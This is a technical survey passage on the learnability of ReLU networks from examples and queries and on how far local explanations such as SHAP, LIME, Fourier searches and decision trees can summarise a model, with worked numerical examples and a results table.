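If s₁ is 1, the first two terms cancel and so do the last two. If s₂ is 1, the terms cancel in different pairs. With a ψ that is zero for every wrong count, the expression meets both conditions. For 100 coordinates, the full formula would have 2¹⁰⁰ terms. Chen and colleagues keep only the terms needed when a few coordinates are ambiguous at once, because more than a few almost never are. The network is still slightly superpolynomial in size, so they add irrelevant inputs until its size is polynomial in the number of inputs.

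The lift without the extra layer shows hardness only for learning to an error below a small threshold, which shrinks polynomially as the number of inputs grows. Its network outputs zero whenever every coordinate is far from the ambiguous zone, and it reveals the parity only on rare inputs with a coordinate at the edge of that zone. A program that always answers zero would therefore have a very small average error. The original lift, with its extra layer, makes even a fixed error of 1/64 hard to reach, because its output equals f on most inputs.

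Starting from parities gives an unconditional result. Any statistical query algorithm that learns two-hidden-layer ReLU networks of polynomial size to such an error needs either superpolynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial in d. The bound applies to queries of any form. The trick of numbering the candidates does not work here because any two of these networks agree on a substantial share of inputs, so a single output does not identify the network. The bound also holds for many other input distributions with independent, symmetric coordinates.

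The hardness result of Chen and colleagues does not contradict an earlier algorithm that learns ReLU networks of any depth in time polynomial in the number of inputs. They explain that this algorithm applies only to networks without biases, and that its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Their hard networks grow with the number of inputs, so this exponential factor grows too.

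Someone with individual examples can still learn the lifted parities by keeping only the inputs where the network reveals the parity, converting them back to bits and using Gaussian elimination. To rule out this attack, Chen and colleagues gave a second version of the theorem, which starts from a problem called learning with rounding.

### Rounding in place of noise

In learning with rounding, the secret is a list of whole numbers between 0 and q − 1. The label for an input is the sum of each input number times the matching secret number, reduced to its remainder after division by q and then rounded. For example, if q = 100, the secret is (37, 81) and the input is (12, 5), then the sum is 444 + 405 = 849 and the remainder is 49. If labels are rounded to the nearest ten, the learner sees only 50. Repeating an input gives the same label, so there is no random noise, but rounding removes the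 exact equations that Gaussian elimination needs.

Chen and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for learning two-hidden-layer networks from examples with random Gaussian inputs could be used to solve the learning with rounding problem in only slightly more than polynomial time. Cryptographers conjecture that no algorithm can solve it that fast when the problem's modulus is polynomial in the length of the secret. Under the same assumption, networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn when the inputs are uniformly random bits.

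Cryptographers could derive the hardness of learning with rounding from more established lattice problems, but for polynomial q they had to fix the number of examples in advance and choose q accordingly. This left a gap in the support for this conjecture, because a learner may ask for any polynomial number of examples after the network is fixed. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, November 2026) closed the gap with a different rounding rule. To compute each label, the rule mixes a block of secret sums, divides the results by q, rounds them down, and adds them modulo q. One choice of q and block size works for every polynomial number of examples.

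Qian showed that two-hidden-layer ReLU networks of polynomial size can compute these labels when the inputs come uniformly from a finite grid. An efficient learner for such networks from noiseless examples would yield efficient quantum algorithms for two standard problems on arbitrary lattices. The first is estimating the length of the shortest vector to within a factor of roughly q, and the second is finding a full set of comparably short vectors. This holds even if the learner runs on a quantum computer and returns a program of any form. The main theorems have been machine-checked in the proof language Lean. The limit is purely computational, because an exhaustive search can find the secret from a number of examples proportional to its length.

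Qian's proof assumes only that the lattice problems are hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient quantum algorithm solves them in every case. This is weaker than the usual cryptographic assumption that randomly generated puzzles are hard, which could be false if the method of generating them has an unnoticed weakness. The proof converts a learner that succeeds on randomly drawn secrets into an algorithm that works on every lattice. The hardness result therefore applies to typical members of the family, not only to a few peculiar ones. The family is still artificial, and because the inputs lie on a grid, the theorem does not replace the one for bell-curve inputs.

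### Positive sums of ReLUs

The hard networks with one hidden layer all depend on output weights of both signs. If every output weight is positive and there are no biases, the network computes

f(x) = β₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + β_k·ReLU(w_k·x)

where each wᵢ is a direction of length 1 and each βᵢ is positive. Diakonikolas and colleagues observed in 2020 that averages involving pairs of coordinates already expose the important directions of such a network. The matrix of these averages is proportional to the sum of the terms βᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ. Because every term pushes the same way, none can cancel another. The eight-unit network F above has two pairs of units with positive weights and two with negative weights, and in its matrix they cancel exactly.

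Their algorithm took time polynomial in the number of inputs d but more than exponential in the number of units k. Later algorithms were still superpolynomial in either k or 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, and Chen and colleagues listed the problem as open in 2022. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, October 2026) solved it with an algorithm that takes time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε for any arrangement of the hidden directions.

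Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the network is a linear function plus a sum of absolute values. The algorithm first finds the linear function from one set of averages and subtracts it. Replacing wᵢ with −wᵢ does not change the remaining absolute values, so the algorithm only needs to find each wᵢ up to sign.

To separate the directions, it uses averages of higher order. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, as a matrix is an array with two. Suitable averages of the output multiplied by products of 2p + 2 coordinates form a tensor that is again a sum with one term for each hidden unit. Combining all but two of its indices with a random probe direction u leaves a matrix proportional to

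Σᵢ βᵢ·(wᵢ·u)²ᵖ·wᵢwᵢᵀ

The high power magnifies small differences in overlap. If one direction has an overlap of 0.6 with the probe and another has 0.3, then with p = 10 the first direction's factor is about a million times larger. The matrix's leading eigenvector, the direction it stretches most, then points almost exactly along the first direction. Other probes align the leading eigenvector with the directions of other units.

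For 100 inputs and p = 10, the full tensor would have 10⁴⁴ entries. Diakonikolas and colleagues estimate the small matrix without constructing the tensor. They use probes with complex-valued coordinates because sampling errors then grow more slowly. This gives a list that includes a rough estimate of every direction with a non-negligible weight. The algorithm repeatedly improves these estimates by reselecting examples in a way that magnifies the remaining error. After each round, it tests the candidates and discards any that are far from every true direction or duplicate another. Finally, an ordinary regression fits the output weights. The result is a linear function plus at most k absolute values, which is a small network.

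The step that isolates one direction fails when some output weights are negative. Some terms in the matrix then have negative factors and can cancel the term that the probe was meant to bring out. The test for good candidates fails for the same reason, since a score near zero could mean either that no true direction is nearby or that two nearby ones cancel. The 2020 lower bounds apply to any algorithm that can run on correlational queries, including this one, so they rule out extending it directly to weights of both signs.

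These results do not rule out other kinds of algorithm. It is still unknown whether random examples are enough to learn one-hidden-layer networks with both signs and no biases in fully polynomial time. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that the best known method takes time (dk/ε) raised to a power proportional to k, the number of units, which is polynomial only if k is fixed. They also cite a 2024 proof that, under a cryptographic assumption, such networks with biases are hard to learn when the labels contain a little random noise.

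Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, reached essentially the same result in the same month and also covered targets that are not exactly positive sums. For these targets, the error caused by the mismatch is at most the error of the best positive sum with k units, multiplied by k³ and a logarithmic factor. With ten units that multiplier exceeds 1,000, so the guarantee is useful only for networks already very close to a positive sum.

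### The boundary by depth

All these theorems apply to learners who have only random examples or averages over them, not to investigators who can choose the inputs or read the weights. "Hard" in the table means that no polynomial-time learner exists or, when the learner queries averages, that it needs superpolynomially many queries or an infeasibly fine tolerance.

| Hidden layers | Inputs | Access model | Assumption | Verdict |
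|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, positive output weights, no biases | Bell curve | Random examples | None | Learnable in polynomial time |
| One, weights of both signs | Bell curve | Correlational queries | None | Hard |
| One, weights of both signs, no biases | Bell curve | Random examples | None | Open |
| One, weights of both signs, with biases | Bell curve | Random examples with slightly noisy labels | Cryptographic | Hard |
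| One | Uniform bits | Random examples | Learning with rounding is hard | Hard |
| Two | Bell curve | Any statistical queries | None | Hard to learn to a very small error |
| Two | Bell curve | Random examples | Learning with rounding is hard | Hard to learn to a very small error |
| Two | Uniform finite grid | Random examples | Lattice problems are hard in the worst case for quantum computers | Hard |
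| Three | Bell curve | Random examples | Local pseudorandom generators exist | Hard |

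## Do explanations of single predictions add up to an account of the whole model?

Investigators who can choose a model's inputs often pick one and query the model on similar inputs to find out why it gave the output it did. Data scientists often go further and treat a collection of these explanations as an account of the whole model.

### Explanations as queries

The simplest local explanation is the gradient at the input, which label queries are enough to estimate.

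LIME queries the model on altered versions of an input, fits a linear formula to the outputs, and gives the formula's coefficients as the explanation. It can alter the input by shifting it slightly at random or by masking, which replaces some features with baseline values such as zero or the data set's average.

SHAP also masks features. For any subset S of features, let v(S) be the average output when the features in S keep their values and the others take values from a randomly drawn baseline input. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in v(S) when that feature is added to S, with features added one at a time in random order. Thirty features have about a billion subsets, so KernelSHAP queries only a sample of masks and fits a linear formula to the outputs by weighted least squares.

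Three methods of explaining a single prediction give different results for the two-unit network 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, SHAP uses four outputs: 0 at (0, 0), 6 at (1, 0), 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 1). Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 6 when x₂ is 0 and 1 when x₂ is 1, so its SHAP value is the average, 3.5. The changes for x₂ are 0 and −5, which average to −2.5. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the straight line from the same baseline to the input and multiplies them by the distance moved in each coordinate, which gives 5 for x₁ and −4 for x₂. The gradient at (1, 1) is 4 for x₁ and −5 for x₂, so it ranks x₂ as more important, while the other two methods rank x₁ first.

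### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. In the example above, 3.5 − 2.5 and 5 − 4 both equal 1. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions, but plain gradients and LIME do not.

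Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves within some interval around its current value. There are two candidate behaviours, such as rising and falling, and the user must choose between them from the attribution alone. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct choice over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For every complete and linear method,

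specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attribution and flips a coin already achieves ½ + ½.

The theorem applies when the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the interval and the model class is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the interval with any continuation outside it made of two linear pieces. Sufficiently large ReLU networks are rich enough, but linear models are not, and their attributions do reveal the behaviour.

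The proof uses linearity to reduce the problem to a function of one feature. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. That average depends on values far from x, so one can keep the function fixed near x and bend it elsewhere until the attribution takes any desired value. Here are three small ReLU networks at the input x = 0.5, with a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1:

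| Function | Output at 0.5 | Average output | Attribution | Slope at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(−x) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The first two models have the same output and the same attribution, but between x = 0 and x = 1 the first rises and the second falls. If x were an applicant's income on some scale and the output a loan score, earning more would raise the score under the first model and lower it under the second. The third model has an attribution of zero even though its output rises as steeply as the first model's. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that interpreted SHAP values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival results.

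This theorem concerns the worst case, but the errors also occur in models that were not contrived to produce them. Consider the functions ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.75. The slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is a/4 − 1. They have opposite signs whenever a is between ½ and 4, which happens in about 31 per cent of cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar result for higher powers. They also show that one can answer such questions correctly from the gradient if the change in the feature is small enough.

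### Experiments and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded how the output changed. Then they checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the change, and whether the attributions identified the features with unusually large effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby points, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, where each pixel counted as a feature, no method clearly beat guessing. The networks were small, and the image experiments used an approximation of SHAP that masked groups of pixels.

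Their remedy is to query the model directly for the behaviour of interest. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of change in the features, and an investigator wants to know whether moving p features by up to δ can raise the output by ε. If it can, the output is also above its starting value at every point within ε/L of the point where it peaks. A random query therefore detects the effect with probability at least (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ, unless the peak is at the edge of the range. For ten pixels of a suspected watermark, with L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, about 22,000 queries give a 90 per cent chance of finding the effect. Twenty pixels require about 210 million. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this exponential growth in the number of queries is unavoidable if nothing more is known about the model.

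### The capacity of masked queries

Even one explanation can require more queries than the investigator can afford. *The Query Channel* models masking as communication over a noisy line. It assumes that the reply is a linear function of the mask plus random noise, and that only k of the d features have non-zero coefficients. Identifying them requires log₂ of the number of possible k-feature subsets, in bits. With bell-curve noise, one reply carries at most

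½·log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

bits, where the signal variance is that of the most informative mask. If the explanation requires more bits per query than the replies can carry, the probability of error approaches 1 as the number of queries grows, for any algorithm. Below that limit, an exhaustive search over subsets succeeds.

Finding five relevant pixels among 10,000 takes about 60 bits, compared with about 22 for five relevant patches among 60. If the signal variance is 100 times the noise variance, each reply carries at most 3.3 bits, so finding the pixels takes at least 18 queries. If the noise variance is 100 times the signal variance, it takes at least about 8,300. The limit therefore matters mostly when the linear formula fits badly.

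A deterministic network always gives the same output for the same mask, so its departures from the formula follow a fixed pattern. *The Query Channel* treats them as Gaussian noise, so for a real network its bound is an approximation, not a theorem. In simulations with interactions between features and no random noise, regressions like those in LIME and KernelSHAP still failed to find the right features reliably. In another test, with 300 queries on one image, the explanation got worse as the number of patches approached 300. That test used an ordinary regression, so some of the loss may come from the method rather than the limit.

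### Local and global description length

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) instead measures how long an explanation has to be, however the investigator finds it. The length is that of the shortest program that computes the explanation. The functions being explained take inputs from a d-dimensional unit cube and change by at most L per unit of distance. One can describe such a function to within δ everywhere by dividing the cube into cells and storing one value for each. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, this takes 64 cells in two dimensions and about a trillion in ten. Near a single input, one value is enough, because the output changes by at most δ within a distance of δ/L.

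Rao states that local descriptions stay short even in larger neighbourhoods, their length growing only logarithmically with the radius. The proof does not establish this. Its program returns a different value in each small region, and the proof omits the space needed to store those values.

The grid is also only an upper bound, since a constant function has a short description in any dimension. Rao's lower bound grows only in proportion to the dimension and cannot hold for constant functions. A counting argument shows that some functions need exponentially long descriptions. With L = 1 and δ = 0.01, a ten-dimensional cube has room for 16¹⁰ separate bumps of height 0.03, each either present or absent. No description can be within 0.01 of two different arrangements, so some arrangement needs about a trillion bits.

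The weights of a particular network, however, describe it completely. A million 16-bit weights take up 16 million bits, and the code to run the network adds little. The exponential bound therefore applies to smooth functions in general and does not show that a given trained network lacks a short description.

### Pooling many explanations

Collecting explanations at many inputs may not overcome these limits. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on a random sample of inputs more than the prediction alone does. They proved that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP values if it could be any decision tree. Their results extend to any finite number of explanations. For example, a differentiable function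 can match every value and slope collected and still take any value at other inputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue similarly that showing that a change to a language model's activations would have altered its response to one prompt does not justify a claim about other prompts without further assumptions.

The same explanations become informative if the investigator knows that the model is simple, for example a shallow tree or a function with small slopes and curvature. Suppose the slope changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The output and gradient at one point predict the output at distance r to within r²/2, so predictions are accurate to within 0.01 up to a distance of about 0.14. At that accuracy, four points are enough to cover a unit interval, but a ten-dimensional unit cube takes at least 120 million. Stronger assumptions help more. One gradient is enough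 if the model is known to be linear, and gradients at well-chosen points can reveal the weights of some shallow networks.

Pooling explanations also cannot restore information that each one leaves out. Suppose a model computes the parity of two or more of its input bits, and masking a bit means flipping it. A linear fit that weights all masks equally gives every bit a coefficient of zero at every input, so pooling these fits gives only zeros. Exact SHAP values with uniformly random bits as the baseline do identify the parity, because each of the k relevant bits receives 1/k of the output and the others receive zero.

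But pooled SHAP values can fail when features are correlated. Many scientists average the absolute SHAP values over a data set and discard features with small averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) showed that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero on all the data and still affect the output there. The feature x₁ in the following model is an example. Let x₁ be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let x₂ always be its absolute value. On these inputs the model outputs the sign of x₁. On mismatched inputs such as (1, 2), which never occur in the data, it outputs −3 if x₁ is positive and 3 if x₁ is negative.

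At (1, 1), fixing x₁ first lowers the average output from 0 to −1, because SHAP combines x₁ = 1 with both values of x₂. Fixing x₁ after x₂ raises it from 0 to 1. The two changes cancel, so the SHAP value of x₁ is zero, as it is at the other three data points. SHAP assigns the whole output to x₂, although x₁ alone determines it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this problem by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values, so that every combination of feature values can occur. In the example, this raises the average absolute SHAP value of x₁ from 0 to 1. They prove that a feature has no effect on any of these combinations exactly when its SHAP value is zero on all of them. If the average over the shuffled data is small, then removing the feature has a limited effect on average, and this also holds for KernelSHAP values. Pooling is therefore useful for finding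 the features that matter, but it does not recover the function, and an average can miss a feature that matters only on very rare inputs.

### Auditing a set of explanations

Pooling also assumes that the explanations are correct. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider an outside auditor who doubts this, such as a group of rejected loan applicants. The auditor has a random sample of inputs, with the model's decision and an explanation for each. Each explanation is a region around the input and a simple rule that should match the model there. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations fail on more than a chosen share of their region.

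To check a rule, the auditor needs other data points in the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that, in the worst case, the auditor needs a number of data points roughly inversely proportional to the probability of the smallest region. If that region contains one input in a million, the auditor needs on the order of a million data points. They also gave an auditing method that needs roughly this many.

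Small regions can be unavoidable in high dimensions. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres of slightly different sizes, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule on a ball around it either mislabels at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of all the data, where d is the number of dimensions. In 20 dimensions, that limit is less than one input in a billion.

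The theorem does not cover SHAP, which specifies neither a region nor a rule. The theorem also assumes that the auditor cannot choose inputs. An auditor who could generate realistic inputs inside a region and query the model on them could check that region's rule with a few hundred queries, however small the region is.

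## Can chosen inputs yield a short, readable summary of a whole model?

An investigator who can choose the inputs can find a hidden parity by querying one input, then flipping each bit in turn and querying again. The output changes exactly when the flipped bit belongs to the hidden subset, so 101 label queries identify a parity on 100 bits. Unlike Gaussian elimination, this method solves no equations and can cope with errors. If a network matches a parity on only 90 per cent of inputs, comparing the outputs before and after a flip from a random starting input gives the right answer at least 80 per cent of the time. With 50 random starting inputs and a majority vote on each bit, 5,050 queries find the whole subset with a probability of at least 98 per cent.

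The vote becomes unreliable if the network follows the parity on 75 per cent of inputs or fewer, because up to half of the comparisons can then be wrong.

### The Goldreich–Levin search

In 1989, Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin devised an algorithm for cryptography that works whenever a parity agrees with the queried function on noticeably more than half of inputs. Two years later, Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour turned it into a general learning method that finds every parity whose Fourier coefficient exceeds a chosen size. For example, a parity that matches the network on 60 per cent of inputs has a coefficient of 0.2. Karchmer (2023) notes in *Agnostic Membership Query Learning with Nontrivial Savings* that finding the best-fitting parity takes polynomial time with label queries and uniform inputs.

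The search splits the parities into those that include bit 1 and those that don't, then splits each group on bit 2, and so on. After each split, it measures the weight of each new group, which is the sum of its members' squared coefficients, and discards the light ones. A group that contains a parity with a coefficient of 0.2 weighs at least 0.04. By Parseval's identity, the weight of all parities together is 1, so at most 25 groups can weigh 0.04 or more at any stage.

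To measure a group's weight, write each input as (u, v), where u contains the bits on which the search has already split and v contains the rest. All the parities in a group include the same subset A of the bits in u. The weight is

W = E[ f(u, v)·χ_A(u) · f(u′, v)·χ_A(u′) ]

where u and u′ are independent and both inputs share the suffix v. For a fixed v, the average of f(u, v)·χ_A(u) over u is a single number. As v varies, these numbers form a function whose Fourier coefficients are exactly those of the group, so the average of their squares is the group's weight. Multiplying two independent samples with the same v gives an unbiased estimate of the square. Random examples on 100 bits almost never share a long suffix, so the investigator has to choose the inputs.

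Here is a function of four bits, each coded as 1 when off and −1 when on. If bit 1 is off, the output is x₂, and if bit 1 is on, the output is x₃x₄. As a sum of parities, this is

f = ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂ + ½x₃x₄ − ½x₁x₃x₄

One group contains the parities that include bit 1 but not bit 2. The average of f·x₁ over the first two bits is ½ when x₃x₄ = −1 and −½ when x₃x₄ = 1. These values cancel when averaged over all inputs, so a statistical query about x₁ would return zero. The group's weight is the average of their squares, which is ¼. With a threshold of 0.2, the search proceeds as follows.

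| Split on | Groups measured | Groups kept | Weight of each kept group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 1 | 2 | 2 | ½ |
| Bit 2 | 4 | 4 | ¼ |
| Bit 3 | 8 | 4 | ¼ |
| Bit 4 | 8 | 4 | ¼ |

The search measures 22 groups to find four parities out of 16, which is slower than checking every parity. But if the input has another 96 bits that don't affect the function's output, the search measures only 790 groups, while the number of parities rises to about 10³⁰.

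About 300,000 pairs of inputs are enough to estimate one weight to within 0.01 with near certainty. Finding every coefficient of at least 0.2 on 100 bits could then take up to about six billion queries. The search returns nothing for functions with no heavy coefficients, such as pseudorandom functions. A version for real-valued inputs looks for waves instead of parities and helps recover some shallow networks.

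### Short lists of features

One possible summary of a classifier is a list of the few features that largely determine its output. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, score a list K by its relevance. Draw a random input, then a second random input that has the same values on the features in K. The relevance of K is the probability that the classifier gives both inputs the same label. For a yes-or-no classifier with independent features, it is

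relevance(K) = ½·(1 + total weight of the Fourier terms that use only features in K)

In the four-bit example, the terms x₂ and x₁x₂ use only bits 1 and 2 and have a total weight of ½, so the relevance of that pair is 75 per cent. This figure also follows directly from the function, because the two outputs always agree when bit 1 is off, where bit 2 determines the output, and agree half of the time when bit 1 is on. Bit 2 alone has a relevance of 62.5 per cent, and bit 1 alone has 50 per cent, the same as an empty list.

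Koriche and Bounia extend the Kushilevitz–Mansour search to features with up to c possible values and to any product distribution, which means that the features are independent but not necessarily uniform. Their algorithm collects the heavy coefficients, drops features that have little weight in them, and tries every list of up to k of the remaining features. With high probability, the relevance of the list it returns is within ε of the best possible. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of queries grows in proportion to

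d·c²ᵏ/ε⁴

where d is the total number of features. If every feature is a yes-or-no fact, each additional feature allowed in the list multiplies the number of queries by about four. This is because the weight of a k-feature list can be spread over 2ᵏ coefficients, so the search has to detect smaller ones.

Koriche and Bounia compared their algorithm with greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the feature that improves relevance most. They used a hundredth of the samples their proof requires. On hidden parities with up to 128 features, their algorithm found the right list in all 130 runs. Greedy selection found it in 7 of 120 runs, because no single feature of a parity improves relevance by itself. In another test, one feature was useful alone but the rest of the answer was a hidden parity. Greedy selection usually chose the useful feature and then stopped.

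The Fourier method's advantage over greedy selection was much smaller on trained networks. These had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units and classified nine tabular data sets with 8 to 20 yes-or-no features. The Fourier method found the best list in 246 of 270 runs and greedy selection in 211, but greedy selection's lists were all within 0.018 of the best relevance. The interactions that cause greedy selection to fail therefore appear to have mattered little in these networks. Greedy selection took a fraction of a second, while the Fourier method took between 4 and 41 minutes for lists of five on the data sets that the paper reports in detail. According to its formula, the Fourier method makes about 35 billion queries for 20 features and lists of five. Since 20 yes-or-no features have only about a million possible inputs, running the network on all of them would have taken far fewer queries.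 With about 60 features, there are too many inputs to do that, but the Fourier method took several hours per run, and the weight was so spread out that no feature passed the filter.

A list of features also doesn't show how they affect the output. For a network that classifies finished games of tic-tac-toe, the best list of three squares is the centre and two corners, with a relevance of 67 per cent. The list doesn't show which contents of those squares lead to which output.

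Assuming that features are independent can make the averages unrealistic. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending, the best list of three features is whether a person is over 31, is under 25, and has more than two prior offences. A product distribution treats the two age features as independent, so the relevance score partly reflects imaginary people who are both over 31 and under 25. Koriche and Bounia name this assumption as a main limitation. Karchmer allows any dependence within large blocks of bits if the blocks are independent of each other, but for 100 bits in two blocks his algorithm takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps. He also notes that if such a method worked for arbitrary input distributions, it would no longer need label queries.

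Surprisingly, the corresponding problem for a single prediction is harder. The goal is to find the shortest list of features that, when held at their current values, usually preserve an input's label. Koriche and Bounia cite proofs that coming within a factor of d^0.99 of the shortest list is NP-hard for neural networks and even for decision trees. The global score is easier to optimise because averaging over all inputs turns it into a sum of Fourier weights.

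### Accurate predictors and small trees

A decision tree shows which features matter and how they combine. If a network computes the same function as some small tree, an investigator with label queries and uniform inputs can obtain an accurate predictor in polynomial time. An input reaches a leaf at depth three, for example, only if three bits have the right values. The formula for this condition is a product of three factors of the form (1 ± x)/2, which expands into eight parities with coefficients of size ⅛. The sizes of these coefficients add up to 1, as they do for a leaf at any depth, so the total for a tree with s leaves is at most s. A limited number of large coefficients therefore account for nearly all of the function, which makes it possible to learn the predictor efficiently.

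The resulting predictor is a sum of parities, which may be hard to read. For example, suppose a decision tree has four levels and 15 tests, each on a different bit, and the two outcomes of each bottom-level test give opposite outputs. Written as a sum, this function has 64 parities of up to four bits each. The sum predicts perfectly, but a person would find the tree much easier to follow.

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that finding the smallest decision tree is hard even with label queries. The investigator may query the function on any input and also receives random examples from some distribution. A decision tree with s leaves computes the function, and the investigator must return a tree with s leaves whose error is below a fixed constant. A polynomial-time algorithm for this would give a randomised polynomial-time algorithm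 for every problem in NP.

The proof starts from vertex cover, the NP-hard problem of finding the fewest vertices of a graph that touch every edge. Koch and colleagues give each vertex one bit and define a function that outputs 1 only if exactly two bits are on and an edge joins those two vertices. A tree for this function can first test the vertices of a cover. If they are all off, no edge has both its vertices on, so the tree can output 0 at once. A graph with a small cover therefore gives a function with a small tree. In a star-shaped graph, for example, every edge meets at the centre, so testing the centre settles half of all inputs.

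For a graph with n vertices, m edges and a smallest cover of k vertices, the smallest tree has at least k + m leaves and at most k + m + mn. The mn term is large enough to hide the difference between a small cover and a slightly larger one. Koch and colleagues therefore define an enlarged function with ℓ additional sets of n bits, for which the two bounds become

(ℓ + 1)(k + m) and (ℓ + 1)(k + m) + mn

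With 100 vertices, 300 edges and ℓ = 10,000, a cover of 50 vertices guarantees a tree with at most 3,530,350 leaves. If every cover has at least 60 vertices, every tree has at least 3,600,360 leaves. The size of the smallest tree therefore distinguishes the two cases. The proof then extends this to trees that are only approximately correct.

Label queries don't help because anyone who has the graph can answer them without knowing its smallest cover. The problem remains NP-hard when the investigator has a complete description of the function, even in the form of a larger decision tree, so the difficulty is in compressing the function rather than getting information about it.

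The theorem depends on a specially constructed input distribution. On uniform inputs, the edge function almost always outputs 0, so a tree with one leaf is accurate. For uniform inputs, Koch and colleagues cite a 2022 algorithm by Guy Blanc and colleagues that uses label queries to find a small tree in almost polynomial time.

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, proved that the problem remains NP-hard even if the tree may be larger than necessary by any constant factor, such as 2 or 100. Their proof replaces the hard function with the parity of its outputs on r separate inputs. If the two cases originally differed in tree size by a factor of 1.1, then with r = 25 they differ by a factor of nearly 11. Under the stronger assumption that satisfiability problems have no randomised quasi-polynomial algorithm, no efficient algorithm can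 achieve even a factor that is almost polynomial in s.

The best general algorithm, published by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler in 1989, finds a decision tree in time n to a power proportional to log s, where n is the number of input bits and s is the number of leaves in the true tree. The tree it finds can also be that large. For 100 bits and 16 leaves, n to the power log₂ s is already 100 million.

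### Interactions between words in a prompt

Researchers have applied sparse Fourier methods to the narrower question of how a language model's output for one prompt depends on which of the prompt's words are present. Each of the n words can be kept or masked, which gives 2ⁿ versions of the prompt, so the output, reduced to a single number such as a logit, is a function of n bits. A heavy parity on several words corresponds to an interaction between them. For example, "never" and "fails" are each negative but together make a film review positive.

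*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds these interactions without checking every combination. It queries the model on structured families of masks, and each family mixes all the coefficients into 256 sums. If only a few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain just one large coefficient. Shifting the masks then changes the sign of that sum in a pattern that depends on which words interact, and an error-correcting code recovers the words from the pattern. Unlike the Kushilevitz–Mansour search, this method fixes all its queries in advance, so the model can process them in parallel.

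The table compares SPEX with the best method that gives each word or sentence a separate score. The accuracy figure is R², the share of the variation in output that a method predicts on new random masks.

| Task and model | Prompt length | Model runs per prompt | Average number of parities | R² of SPEX | R² of best separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 32–63 words | 22,000–28,000 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
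| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 1,024–2,047 words | About 43,000 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Llama 3.2 3B | 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Questions about several articles, Llama 3.2 3B | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

About 80 parities, out of more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, predict most of the variation for long reviews. But on long paragraphs, SPEX predicts only half of the variation and hardly improves on separate scores. The masks also hide about half of the words at random, so R² mostly measures predictions on broken text. The models are small by current standards.

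One case study did check an interaction on intact text. Kang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the people, and the model answered wrongly about 92 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley". However, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing them with synonyms made little difference. SPEX found an interaction between both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to almost zero.

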